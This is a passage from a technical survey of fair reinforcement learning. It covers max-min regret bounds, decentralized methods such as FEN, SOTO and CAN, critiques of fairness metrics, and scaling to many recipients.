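Another approach, used by Mandal and Gan's learner, is optimism. Before each run, the learner considers every transition rule close enough to the observed frequencies, and chooses the rule and policy that together give the highest minimum return across agents. If the policy does worse than predicted, the run provides data that correct the estimated rule.

They measure performance by regret, which is the sum over runs of the best achievable minimum less the minimum under the policy actually used. After $T$ runs of $H$ steps, the regret is at most of order $H^2 S\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithms, and it does not grow with the number of recipients. The average shortfall per run therefore halves when the number of runs quadruples. If the true transition rule $P$ is among the plausible ones, the optimistic model $\tilde P_t$ predicts a minimum at least as high as the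 best achievable one, so

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \big|\, v_i(\pi_t; \tilde P_t) - v_i(\pi_t; P) \,\big|.$$

All recipients share one transition rule, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the same bound, computed from the model's errors, holds for the error in every recipient's return. Taking the largest error over more recipients therefore does not raise the bound. The same argument gives the Gini bound mentioned earlier, because the Gini weights add up to 1.

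The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, a central policy and known reward functions, and an appendix extends it to unknown rewards. Adding recipients does not weaken the guarantee, but adding agents does. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million joint actions, which raises the factor $\sqrt A$ from 2 for a single agent to 1,024.

Ju and colleagues prove a similar bound with a different optimistic planner. The planner adds a confidence margin to each estimated reward and solves a convex program with finitely many variables, whereas Mandal and Gan's program has infinitely many and needs the ellipsoid method on its dual. For max-min, the leading term over $K$ runs is also of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$. Another term is proportional to the number of recipients but, apart from logarithms, does not grow with $K$, so it matters less as runs accumulate. The theorem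 assumes finitely many states and actions, runs of fixed length, and noisy rewards between 0 and 1 that the learner observes for every recipient at each state and action it visits.

Their result on the number of samples contains an error. Solving the regret bound for the number of runs squares the constant that depends on the fairness objective, but the theorem uses it unsquared. For max-min, the constant is one over the number of recipients, and squaring it removes the leading term's dependence on that number, so the stated count is sufficient but larger than necessary. For alpha-fairness with returns close to zero, the constant is greater than 1, so the stated leading term is too small.

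Max-min learning is in general at least as hard as learning for a single reward, because the two problems are the same when all recipients have identical rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ on the regret for a single reward, once there are enough runs. The leading term of Ju and colleagues' bound is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{HS}$, which is 100 when there are 100 states and 100 steps, so there may be room for a better algorithm.

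When a learner has only a fixed dataset, the same paper recommends the opposite, which is to lower each reward by a margin for uncertainty and then maximize welfare. This keeps the planner from relying on actions that the data barely cover. For max-min, the shortfall is at most twice the total uncertainty along the path of the best policy, regardless of the number of recipients.

Optimistic and pessimistic estimates can differ on who is worst off. Suppose the learner estimates recipient 1's value as 10, give or take 1, and recipient 2's as 11, give or take 3. The optimistic values are 11 and 14, so recipient 1 looks worst off. The pessimistic values are 9 and 8, so recipient 2 does. This problem doesn't arise in either paper's theorems, because each visit to a state provides equally good information about every recipient. In a system that observes some people less often, optimistic estimates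 would make those people look better off than they may be, and the learner would correct this only if it kept observing them.

### A weaker regret for the game

Mandal and Gan's second algorithm plays the game between a policy and a weight player. Before each run, the weight player chooses non-negative weights with a bounded sum, and afterwards it learns only the resulting weighted payoff. The regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, a factor of $H$ better, but this regret compares the best achievable minimum with the minimum of the recipients' total returns over all runs.

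If the policy alternates for 100 runs between the two actions that pay (1, 0) and (0, 1), each recipient gets a total of 50. That is the most that both can have, so the weaker regret is 0. The ordinary regret is 50, because the worse-off recipient in each run gets 0 instead of 0.5. Mandal and Gan argue that the weaker measure suits settings in which the same people take part in every run and care about their totals.

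The algorithm takes the max-min value as an input. This value isn't known in advance, but the proof shows that any upper bound on it works, such as $H$ when rewards are at most 1. The theorem also requires the number of recipients to be at most $S^2A/\log A$, or about 1,150 with 20 states and 4 actions. This condition keeps the weight player's error, which grows with the square root of the number of recipients, below the policy's error.

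A mixture with low weak regret may contain no good policy, as with the averaged policies in the section on games. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) makes this point about a related game with constraints, where a mixture can be close to the game's value without including any policy that meets all the constraints.

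### ERAM with estimated values

ERAM, the single-loop method from the section on games, has a guarantee for its latest policy instead of an average. Byeon and colleagues extend it to estimated values. If every estimate is within $\delta$ of the true value, the distance from the solution after $t$ rounds is at most

$$C\rho^t + D\,\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \rho < 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

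Here $C$ and $D$ are constants, and $\varepsilon$ sets the step sizes, not the accuracy. The policy's step size is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the weight player's is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The first term goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, but the second does not. Each round adds new estimation error and removes only about a fraction $\varepsilon^2/2$ of the old error, so errors from many rounds accumulate. With a discount factor of 0.95, the theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be below about 0.028, so the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ is at least about 1,300.

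To bring the error down to $e$, the estimates must be accurate to about $\varepsilon^2 e$. The required number of samples for each state-action pair is of order

$$\frac{n}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^6\, e^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. With two recipients, $\gamma = 0.95$, $e = 0.1$ and the largest permitted $\varepsilon$, this is about $4 \times 10^{15}$ before any constants. The neural version trained for 100,000 steps in total on the four-road junctions, so the bound doesn't explain why it worked there.

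The factor $n$ appears because the proof draws fresh samples for each recipient. If the reward functions are known, the same sampled transition can be used for every recipient, and the union bound used with Hoeffding's inequality would replace $n$ with $\log n$. The theorem also assumes a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action, estimates that are accurate for every policy and weight vector, a policy stored as a table of action probabilities, and the impractically large entropy coefficient for the weight player described earlier.

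ERAM reduces the noise in its weights by raising the old weights to a power $\beta$ in each update, which makes the logarithm of a weight a moving average of past estimates. If the policy changes slowly and the errors are independent between rounds, this multiplies the noise in the logarithm by $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$. At $\beta = 0.67$, the value selected for ERAM on both four-road junctions, the noise falls to 44 per cent of its unaveraged level, as if each round had five times as many runs. However, the weights respond to policy changes with a delay, because they partly reflect the returns of older policies.

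The experiments do not test this defence directly. ERAM beat GGF-PPO, which selects the lowest estimate in each batch, but it may have done so because it cycled less, because it was less sensitive to noise, or both. Byeon and colleagues tried 64 and 128 steps of experience per update and minibatches of 16 and 32. The best setting for ERAM and ARAM used the larger value of each in all three traffic problems, which suggests that more data per update helped, but they do not report the scores for the smaller values.

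Their final scores are also biased downward, since each is the lowest of several averages over 32 runs. If all 16 lanes had equal expected returns and independent, normally distributed errors, the score would be too low by about 0.31 standard deviations of a single lane's return. The score of a policy that neglected one lane would have almost no bias, so the comparison slightly understates the advantage of policies that treat the lanes equally.

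## Fair policies when agents act separately

Most of the methods so far assume a central policy that chooses every agent's action. For nine traffic-light controllers with four signal phases each, that policy would have to choose among 262,144 joint actions using live data from all nine junctions. Designers therefore often want decentralized execution, in which each agent acts on its own observations, even if the agents trained together. Decentralized execution lowers the best achievable minimum in some problems and makes it harder for an agent to tell which agent is worst off.

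### What separation costs

Suppose two agents each choose to go or wait, and an agent earns 1 only if it goes alone. As in the earlier left-right example, a shared coin toss gives each agent 0.5 on average, but independent choices do worse. If agent 1 goes with probability $p$ and agent 2 independently with probability $q$, their expected returns are

$$v_1 = p(1-q), \qquad v_2 = q(1-p).$$

The product $v_1 v_2$ equals $p(1-p) \cdot q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/16, so the lower return is at most 0.25. The agents reach this when both go half the time.

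Unequal divisions also lose value. The values of independent agents always satisfy $\sqrt{v_1} + \sqrt{v_2} \le 1$, so if agent 1 gets 0.64, agent 2 gets at most 0.04, compared with 0.36 under a shared lottery. The frontier curves inward between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the set of value vectors is not convex.

When agents act separately, the game between a policy player and a weight player is no longer guaranteed to have the same value whichever player moves first. With equal weights, the best independent policies always send one agent and never the other, for a weighted return of 0.5. Unequal weights allow a higher weighted return, so the game's value is 0.5 when the weight player moves first. But no pair of independent policies gives both agents more than 0.25. Averaging the policies from many training rounds closes this gap only if both agents randomly pick the same round, which again requires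 a shared random signal.

Repetition can also help. The agents could randomize until one of them goes alone and then take turns. This wastes one step on average, so over 100 steps each agent earns almost 50. However, an agent that waited earns 0 whether or not the other agent went, so it needs to know the other agent's reward to tell when the turns have started.

### Problems with guarantees

Separation costs nothing if the agents' contributions to each recipient simply add up. Suppose several reservoirs each supply water to some of the same districts, and each reservoir's state depends only on its own releases. If $r_{ij}$ is the reward that agent $j$ produces for recipient $i$, then

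$$v_i = \sum_j \sum_{s_j, a_j} d_j(s_j, a_j)\, r_{ij}(s_j, a_j),$$

where $d_j$ is agent $j$'s own list of visit frequencies. Each $d_j$ ranges over a polytope and the returns are linear in all of them, so the achievable value vectors again form a convex polytope.

Given weights $w_i$ on the recipients, each agent $j$ can then plan separately by solving an ordinary single-agent problem with reward $\sum_i w_i r_{ij}$, without knowing the other agents' states. The agents need to communicate only to set the weights, which depend on how all the recipients' returns compare. In a network where each agent affects only nearby recipients, neighbours can add up the returns locally and pass the totals on. The go-or-wait problem cannot be split this way, because its reward depends on the combination of two agents' choices.

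Guarantees also exist for some problems where agents can collide but the state doesn't change. In *My Fair Bandit* (2020), Bistritz, Baharav and colleagues study agents who each pick one of several options, such as radio channels, and earn nothing if they pick the same one. The agents cannot communicate and do not know in advance what each option is worth to them. Suppose agent 1 gets 0.9 from channel A and 0.4 from channel B, while agent 2 gets 0.5 from A and 0.2 from B. Giving A to agent 1 and B to agent 2 yields the highest total, but the max-min assignment swaps them, which raises the lowest reward from 0.2 to 0.4.

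The agents can find this assignment by searching for the highest threshold that every agent can meet. An agent that collides picks at random from the channels it values at or above the threshold, and an agent that does not collide stays on its channel. At a threshold of 0.4, agent 1 accepts both channels and agent 2 accepts only A, so agent 1 eventually settles on B. At 0.5, both accept only A and keep colliding, which shows that the threshold is too high. Bistritz and colleagues prove that their method's regret grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

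Their benchmark is the best fixed assignment, though. If the agents in the example gave A to agent 1 in one round out of eight, both would average about 0.46.

### FEN

In larger problems, agents have to learn both how to earn rewards and when to give way. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced FEN (Fair-Efficient Network), an early deep learning method for this. Each agent tracks $u_i$, its average reward per step so far, and $\bar u$, the average of this number over all agents. It then learns to maximize

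$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u / c}{\epsilon + |u_i/\bar u - 1|},$$

where $c$ is the highest reward an agent can get in one step and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The numerator rewards the agent for the team's efficiency, and the denominator penalizes it for being above or below the average. If four agents share a resource that pays 1 per step and they never waste it, an agent exactly at the average gets 2.5. An agent 20 per cent above or below gets 0.83.

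Agents estimate $\bar u$ by gossip. Each agent starts with its own $u_i$ as its estimate and repeatedly moves it towards its neighbours' estimates. If three agents in a line start with 0, 3 and 6, one round gives 1, 3 and 5, and the next gives about 1.7, 3 and 4.3. The estimates converge to the average of 3, although the outer two agents never communicate directly.

The policy has two levels. Every 25 or 50 steps, a controller network picks one of four sub-policies. One maximizes the agent's own reward. The other three each learn to reach situations that the controller associates with that sub-policy, so they behave differently. In one test they learned to keep away from the resources in different corners of the map, which gave the controller several ways to leave resources to other agents. The controller mostly chose the self-interested sub-policy when the agent was below average.

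This objective differs from max-min. Agents 1 and 3 each get a lower FEN reward under (3, 4, 5) than under (2, 2, 2), although every agent is better off under (3, 4, 5). Jiang and Lu prove that the optimal policies use all the resources and share them equally, but they assume that agents can divide the resources in any proportion over time. The proofs also consider changes that all agents make together, so they do not show that agents that learn separately will find these policies.

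The best-known test is the Matthew Effect, named after the saying that the rich get richer. Ten agents of different sizes collect items on a map, and each item makes an agent larger and faster. The table shows the number of items per run, averaged over five training runs.

| Training objective | Total | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 791 | 1 | 202 |
| Average return of all agents | 527 | 2 | 126 |
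| Minimum return of all agents | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| FEN, exact average | 830 | 79 | 94 |
| FEN, gossip | 841 | 76 | 95 |
| FEN's reward, no sub-policies | 251 | 23 | 26 |
| Random actions | 84 | 1 | 22 |

Agents trained directly on the minimum utility did worse than random ones. The minimum stays near zero until every agent has collected something, and one agent's action rarely changes it, so it gives almost no training signal. FEN's reward instead depends on how each agent is doing relative to the others.

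Central control did not solve this training problem. In a smaller test with four agents sharing one resource on a grid, separate agents trained to maximize the minimum used the resource 47 per cent of the time, while a central policy trained for the same objective used it 12 per cent of the time. A central policy can in principle do anything separate agents can, so the difference reflects how hard the central policy was to train.

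### SOTO

Unlike FEN, which fixes the fairness objective in advance, SOTO (Self-Oriented Team-Oriented networks; Zimmer et al., 2021) works with any welfare function that has a gradient, such as generalized Gini welfare or alpha-fairness. It uses the same weighted policy gradient as GGF-PPO, but no agent can compute all the advantages alone. Each agent therefore estimates the advantages of its own recipients from its own observations and sends them to the others during training. Every agent then sums the advantages using the welfare weights and updates its policy with the result.

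In the go-or-wait problem, this can teach an agent to yield. Suppose both agents go half the time, and agent 1 is worse off because of earlier steps, so the Gini weights are 2/3 for agent 1 and 1/3 for agent 2. Each expects 0.25 from the next step. If agent 1 goes alone, its advantage is 0.75, agent 2's is −0.25, and the weighted sum is 0.42. Agent 2 then learns to wait more often, although it earned nothing. If agent 2 goes alone, the weighted sum is only 0.08.

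The weighted sum also reflects other agents' actions, so an agent may forget how to earn rewards while it learns to share. SOTO uses two networks to prevent this. The self-oriented network trains only on the agent's own recipients. The team-oriented network trains on the weighted sum, and its inputs include the self-oriented network's proposed action probabilities and the neighbours' returns. An agent that is worse off than its neighbours can therefore copy the self-oriented proposal. Agents mostly act on the self-oriented network at first, and the probability of using it falls steadily, reaching zero halfway through training. When Zimmer and colleagues trained a single network on the same schedule, it did about as well at first but lost what it had learned as training shifted to the team objective.

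After training, agents send only their recipients' returns to their neighbours, but training takes more messages. With 100 agents, three neighbours each, one recipient per agent and batches of 50 steps, the paper's formulas give about 104 numbers sent per agent per step if everyone shares advantages with everyone, and 6 if agents communicate only with neighbours. FEN sends 30 with ten rounds of gossip to three agents, and needs more rounds if information travels slowly through the network.

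The derivation assumes that each recipient's return depends on only one agent. This fails when a driver crosses three junctions, or when an agent's reward depends on another agent waiting. The paper's convergence theorem includes an error term for such effects, and the paper acknowledges that neglecting this term is not reasonable when agents depend on each other. The theorem also assumes that returns are concave in the policies' parameters, which is false in the go-or-wait problem. Agent 1's return there is 1 at $(p, q) = (1, 0)$ and 0 at $(0, 1)$, but only 0.25 halfway between them, where concavity would require at least 0.5. A version of the theorem that assumes concavity only near the starting point guarantees a local optimum.

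### What the SOTO experiments found

Zimmer and colleagues repeated FEN's tests with better-tuned learners. Their self-interested agents did almost twice as well as Jiang and Lu's, so part of FEN's original lead came from weak baselines. In the Matthew Effect, SOTO with Gini welfare had a higher total and minimum than FEN. In a variant where only two of the ten agents could collect one type of item, FEN kept these two close to the average, while SOTO with alpha-fairness let them collect many more of those items.

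The resource-sharing grid shows how much the methods depend on communication. The worst-off of the four agents can hold the resource at most 25 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of time the resource was in use, then the percentage of time the worst-off agent held it.

| Method | Training messages to all | Training messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested agents | 100; 0 | 100; 0 |
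| FEN | 93; 15 | 72; 4 |
| One network, Gini welfare | 91; 20 | 79; 2 |
| SOTO, Gini welfare | 91; 20 | 87; 2 |
| SOTO, alpha-fairness | 94; 16 | 94; 0 |

With messages to all, agents that trained one network on Gini welfare did as well as SOTO, so SOTO's second network brought no benefit in this easy problem. With messages only to neighbours, every method left the worst-off agent with almost nothing. Neighbours are agents within one square of each other, so an agent farther away cannot tell the holder of the resource that it has been waiting. FEN also did badly in the second column, although its gossip could reach any agent.

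The traffic test simulated a 3 × 3 grid of junctions, each with its own controller and each treated as one recipient. SOTO had the lowest total waiting time and FEN the highest. Self-interested controllers did worse than a fixed signal cycle with tuned timing. Zimmer and colleagues attribute FEN's result to a vicious circle in which several controllers choose a bad sub-policy at the same time, the average drops, and the others lower their own performance to stay close to it. Treating the two roads at each junction as separate recipients did not make the result fairer.

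The data center test used the same network as the GGF-PPO experiments, but each of the 16 computers set its own bandwidth. SOTO achieved a high total bandwidth and divided it more equally than FEN did. Giving every computer the same fixed allowance divided bandwidth most equally but produced a lower total.

The Gini weights halved with each rank, as in the GGF-PPO experiments, and alpha-fairness used $\alpha = 0.9$. Both settings are mild, so the results do not show that separate agents can reach the max-min policy.

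### Updating one agent at a time

When several agents change their policies at once, each one's improvement can cancel another's. In the go-or-wait problem, two agents that both usually wait may both learn to go. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) avoids this by updating agents one at a time in a random order, with each agent accounting for the new policies of those updated before it. All agents maximize the sum of α-fair utilities, and each update is penalized for moving far from the old policy.

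The paper proves that this procedure never lowers the objective, and that the policies it approaches form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the objective by changing only its own policy. Unlike SOTO's theorem, this result does not assume concavity.

A Nash equilibrium can still be very unfair. If agent 1 always goes and agent 2 always waits, agent 2 gets nothing. Agent 2 cannot change this by going, because the two would then collide, and agent 1 would lose reward by going less often without helping agent 2, so the outcome is an equilibrium for every value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and the constant of 0.1 that the paper adds to each return, it scores −2.21, while the equilibrium in which both go half the time scores −2.10. The theorem requires every action to keep some small probability, but with these numbers the unfair equilibrium remains if that probability is below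 about 0.11. An agent that updates alone cannot make the joint change needed to improve the score.

The guarantee also requires very small steps. With two agents, advantages of up to 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and the same $\alpha$ and constant, the coefficient on the penalty is about 8.8 million. The practical versions, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO, adapt existing algorithms that update agents in turn to maximize a shared reward. Both versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on each update, so the theorem does not cover them.

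The experiments used two social dilemmas, in which each agent can gain at the group's expense. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough unpicked. In CleanUp, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. The fair versions collected slightly more apples than the originals in Harvest and divided them more equally. Inequality mostly fell as $\alpha$ rose from 0.5 to 1.5. In CleanUp, the fair versions collected barely more apples than the originals, and a simpler algorithm without a guarantee seemed to do better.

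Training became unstable when $\alpha$ was above 1, because most of the weight went to the weakest learners, whose noisy progress drove everyone's updates. This instability matters for max-min, which needs a much higher $\alpha$, as the earlier comparison of A and C showed. The method also requires positive rewards and agents that observe the full state.

### Agents with interests of their own

The simpler algorithm in that comparison comes from *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026), which drops the assumption that every agent maximizes the team's welfare. Each agent instead maximizes the logarithm of its own return plus $\alpha$ times the sum of the logarithms of the others' returns, where $\alpha$ now measures altruism. The agents are selfish at $\alpha = 0$ and all maximize Nash welfare at $\alpha = 1$.

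In a two-player dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation pays each player $R$, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets $T$ and leaves the other with $S$. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if neither player gains by defecting, which requires

$$(1+\alpha)\log R \;\ge\; \log T + \alpha \log S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha \ge \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}.$$

With $T = 4$, $R = 3$ and $S = 1$, the threshold is 0.26. It would be 0.5 if the players added returns instead of their logarithms. The logarithm makes cooperation easier to sustain because it gives more weight to the victim's loss, and the threshold approaches zero as $S$ does.

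The condition does not rule out bad equilibria. If mutual defection gives each player 2, it remains an equilibrium in this example at every altruism level up to 1, because a player who cooperates alone gets only 1. Xu and colleagues extend the objective to problems with changing states, where expected returns replace the payoffs, and derive policy gradients for it. Like alpha-fairness, the method needs positive returns.

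### Free-riding on a fair team

A team that protects its worst-off member is vulnerable if one agent stops cooperating, because the defector can take the rewards that the others give up to help whoever is behind. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) tests this in a game similar to the go-or-wait problem. In each of 100 steps, six agents choose whether to claim or yield one unit of a resource. A sole claimer gets the whole unit, and if nobody claims, it goes to the worst-off agent. If $m \ge 2$ agents claim, a fraction $c$ of the unit is lost and each claimer gets $(1-c)/m$.

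When $c = 1$, contesting a defector destroys the unit and gains the contesting agent nothing. When $c$ is lower, a worst-off agent who contests gets $(1-c)/2$ instead of 0, and the defector's share falls from 1 to the same amount. At $c = 0.5$, each gets 0.25 and half the unit is lost. The team should therefore contest only when someone is free-riding, and with as few agents as possible.

Savcı measures exploitation by a factor $\rho$, which is a defector's share of the delivered total divided by an equal share. A value of 1 is fair, and 6 means a lone defector got everything. When teams trained without defectors, none of the existing fair objectives worked well both against a defector and when everyone cooperated. Agents trained on Gini welfare wasted nothing but always yielded, so $\rho$ was 6. SOTO's agents always claimed, which gave $\rho = 1$ but wasted the full fraction $c$ at every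 step, even when everyone cooperated. FEN's agents ended up at one of these two extremes, depending on the run.

Savcı's alternative is CAN (Cross-Attention Networks). Each agent sees how much every agent has collected and how often it has claimed, and an attention layer sets the weight given to each of the others. The training objective is the cooperators' average return minus the standard deviation of their returns. In each of six training rounds, a new defector learns to exploit the current team and joins a pool of opponents, and the team then trains against the whole pool.

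CAN kept $\rho$ between 1.2 and 1.5 against a new defector that learned to exploit the finished team, and it delivered about 98 per cent of the resource when everyone cooperated. A defector that always claims did much better than the learned one. All the teams in the table trained against a pool of defectors. Each cell gives the percentage of the resource delivered with no defector, followed by $\rho$ for the more successful of the two kinds of defector.

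| Objective | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.7$ | $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 97; 1.3 | 97; 1.7 | 99; 2.3 | 100; 3.9 |
| Gini welfare | 94; 1.6 | 98; 2.0 | 99; 2.9 | 99; 4.8 |
| SOTO | 90; 1.6 | 98; 2.0 | 97; 2.5 | 99; 4.3 |
| FEN | 70; 1.0 | 50; 1.0 | 37; 1.8 | 63; 4.1 |

At $c = 0.9$, a persistent defector got about two thirds of what CAN's team received. The learned defector did worse because it avoided punishment, mostly by waiting until the last quarter of the run to claim. Savcı calls this deterrence rather than immunity. At high $c$, contesting returns so little that the team does not keep contesting an agent that ignores it.

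Savcı concludes that adversarial training alone cannot fix the existing fair objectives. But the comparison changed the network as well as the objective, since the other methods kept their simpler networks without attention. Replacing CAN's attention layer with plain averaging raised $\rho$ from 1.37 to 1.78 on average, although part of this came from a shorter training run. The evidence therefore does not separate the effect of the objective from that of the network. CAN's objective also has a flaw like FEN's, because it scores (3, 3, 3) above (3, 3, 10).

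The defence weakens in larger teams. In a team of 24 at $c = 0.9$, a policy trained with six agents let a lone defector reach $\rho = 8.8$, because one defector changes the team's averages very little and the others notice it late. The policy did well when the share of defectors stayed at one in six. When the richest claimer won the whole contested amount, a worst-off agent gained nothing by contesting, and $\rho$ was about 5.5 with six agents.

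CAN is also not fully decentralized, because every agent sees everyone's totals and claim rates, and the game's rules give unclaimed units to the worst-off agent. In Savcı's game, a central allocator that always gives the unit to whoever has least is perfectly fair and wastes nothing. A designer who can collect the same information in one place and enforce the allocation has little reason to use CAN.

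### What summary measures hide

Many of these experiments report fairness as the coefficient of variation or the Gini index, a similar measure based on the gaps between every pair of agents. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, in *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (2026), object that such measures do not show which agents are doing badly or whether the shortfall is concentrated on a few of them. If two identical agents get 1 and 3 in every run, each run has the same coefficient of variation whether the agents swap places between runs or the same one always gets 1.

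The measures can also fail to reflect how badly off the worst-off agent is. Suppose ten agents have an average return of 10. In one outcome, one agent gets 1 and the others get 11 each. In another, one agent gets 19 and the others get 9 each. Both outcomes have a coefficient of variation of 0.3 and the same Gini index, but the lowest return is 1 in the first and 9 in the second.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a measure called Minimum Reallocation of Excess. It ignores differences within a tolerance band around the average and records how far each agent lies outside the band, as an excess $e_i$. The measure is then

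$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |e_i - \bar e|,$$

where $\bar e$ is the average excess. They train agents to maximize the total return while keeping $H$ below a limit, using a Lagrange multiplier, and report that this lowers $H$ in two cooperative games at similar total returns.

The individual excesses show who lies outside the band, but $H$ is another summary. With a band of 10 per cent, it gives both ten-agent outcomes a score of 7.2, because it treats being above the average the same as being below it. The paper acknowledges this and suggests separate measures for each side.

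A more serious problem is that $H$ is zero whenever all the excesses are equal. If two agents get nothing and two get 10, all four returns are equally far from the average, so $H = 0$. If a better-off agent then gives 1 to a worse-off one, the returns become (1, 0, 9, 10) and $H$ rises to 1. This contradicts the paper's claim that $H$ satisfies the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle. It would be simpler to publish each agent's average return over many runs and the lowest return in a typical run, which would show who does badly and how badly.

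## Scaling to many recipients and large models

Few of the experiments so far had more than 16 recipients, and most used neural networks that are tiny by current standards. Controlling a whole city, or serving millions of users with a language model, involves more recipients, a larger environment (more states and actions) and a larger model. Different methods fail as each of these grows.

The linear programs can handle many recipients, since Gini welfare adds only about $n^2$ constraints for $n$ recipients, but they need a constraint for every state, so they fail in large environments. Weighted policy gradients such as GGF-PPO and ERAM avoid the per-state constraints, and each extra recipient adds little more than one output to the critic network. However, they train the policy for a long time (ERAM took up to six hours on one simulated junction), and every training run takes a lot of compute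 when a model has billions of parameters. Language-model researchers therefore sort people into a few groups, and some of their methods reuse already trained models.

### Data for every weighting at once

*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* establishes how the need for data grows with the number of reward functions. The learner knows $m$ reward functions, with values between 0 and 1, but not the transition probabilities. It has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. From one dataset, it must be able to produce a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best weighted return for any weights, including weights that someone chooses later. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the number of simulator queries this takes is of order

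$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{S,\ \log(e m)\},$$

up to logarithms of the other quantities. The last factor is 1 for a single reward, 7.9 for a thousand rewards and 23.8 for eight billion. It never exceeds $S$, because $S$ times the single-reward data is enough for every possible reward function. Earlier bounds for this task with a simulator grew in proportion to $m$.

The logarithm appears because an average of a few recipients' rewards can approximate any weighted average of all $m$ recipients' rewards. With 80 state-action pairs, for any weights, some unweighted average of 289 rewards, with repeats allowed, is within 0.1 of the weighted reward at every state and action, whether there are a thousand recipients or a billion. There are at most $m^{289}$ such averages, and the data needed to cover them all grows with the logarithm of that number. Finer accuracy requires averaging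 more rewards, which would make the data requirement much larger. The proof avoids this by moving from coarse to fine approximations in steps and showing that each step adds little variance.

Covering all weightings is more demanding than finding the best policy for each recipient. In an example from the paper, three actions give the two recipients rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). The best policies for the individual recipients take the first and second actions, and choosing between them with equal probability gives each recipient 0.5 on average. The max-min choice is the third action, which is best only under weightings that include both recipients.

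The theorem is about weighted sums, but it implies an upper bound for max-min. This is an inference from the theorem, not one of the paper's results. Let $\hat\pi_w$ be the policy that the learner returns for weights $w$, let $L(w)$ be the best possible weighted return, and let $\mu$ range over lotteries between the returned policies. Then

$$\max_\mu \min_i v_i(\mu) \;=\; \min_w \max_\mu \sum_i w_i v_i(\mu) \;\ge\; \min_w \sum_i w_i v_i(\hat\pi_w) \;\ge\; \min_w L(w) - \varepsilon.$$

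The equality holds by the minimax theorem, and $\min_w L(w)$ is the max-min value, as shown in the section on games. Some lottery over the returned policies therefore gives the worst-off recipient a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. To find it, the learner can play the game against a weight player and measure the returns in fresh runs. The number of rounds and the number of runs per round both grow with $\log m$, so the total data grows at most as a power of $\log m$. The same argument applies to Gini welfare, which is also a minimum over weightings.

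Because max-min needs one good policy rather than one for every weighting, the lower bound does not apply to it, and it may need less data than the formula suggests.

The theorem assumes that the learner already knows every recipient's reward function. When the recipients are people, the designer usually has to learn each person's reward function from feedback given by that person or by similar people. The constants are also very large. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 rewards, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the explicit count for the logarithmic bound is about $5 \times 10^{15}$ queries. The formula describes how the number of queries grows, but it doesn't estimate how much data a practical system needs.

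### Interchangeable recipients

If the recipients are interchangeable, adding more of them hardly makes the problem harder. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak et al., 2024) studies systems of $N$ smaller decision processes that affect each other only through a shared budget. In its example, $N$ machines wear out and a crew can replace a limited number at each step.

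The problem is symmetric if all machines follow the same rules, use the same resources, and have the same chance of starting in any given condition. In that case, a policy that maximizes the average and treats interchangeable recipients alike is also the best Gini policy (see the section on smooth approximations), so the designer can drop the fairness objective and use methods that maximize a sum.

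A policy that treats machines alike needs only the number of machines in each condition as input. With three conditions, five machines have $3^5 = 243$ joint states but only 21 possible combinations of counts. A hundred machines have about $5 \times 10^{47}$ joint states but only 5,151 combinations of counts. Tu and colleagues instead give their neural network the proportion of machines in each condition, so its size does not depend on the number of machines. The network outputs a priority score for each pair of condition and action, and a sampling procedure uses these scores to assign actions until the budget runs out.

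The table shows Gini welfare in small problems with three conditions per machine, where a linear program can find the exact optimum. Each Gini weight is half the previous one. The Whittle index is a standard rule that ranks machines by the value of replacing them. The ordinary learner maximizes the sum without counting.

| Method | Exponential costs, 2 machines | Exponential costs, 5 machines | Quadratic costs, 2 machines | Quadratic costs, 5 machines |
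|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 14.19 | 13.77 | 16.17 | 15.91 |
| Counting learner | 14.12 | 12.96 | 16.14 | 15.87 |
| Counting learner, trained on 2 to 5 machines | 14.11 | 13.28 | 16.14 | 15.86 |
| Whittle index | 14.07 | 12.47 | 16.17 | 15.86 |
| Ordinary learner | 13.56 | 12.83 | 15.36 | 14.73 |
| Replacement in turn | 10.05 | 11.87 | 9.73 | 14.64 |
| Random | 9.67 | 8.95 | 10.15 | 11.98 |

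With exponential costs, the counting learner's gap to the optimum grew from 0.5 per cent with two machines to 6 per cent with five. Tu and colleagues also tested 10 to 100 machines, with enough budget to replace a tenth of them at each step. The counting learner scored higher than the Whittle index throughout, and its running time grew linearly. A network trained on 10 machines did about as well on 20 to 100 machines as networks trained for those sizes. Nobody knows the exact optimum for these larger problems, so the gap there could be wider.

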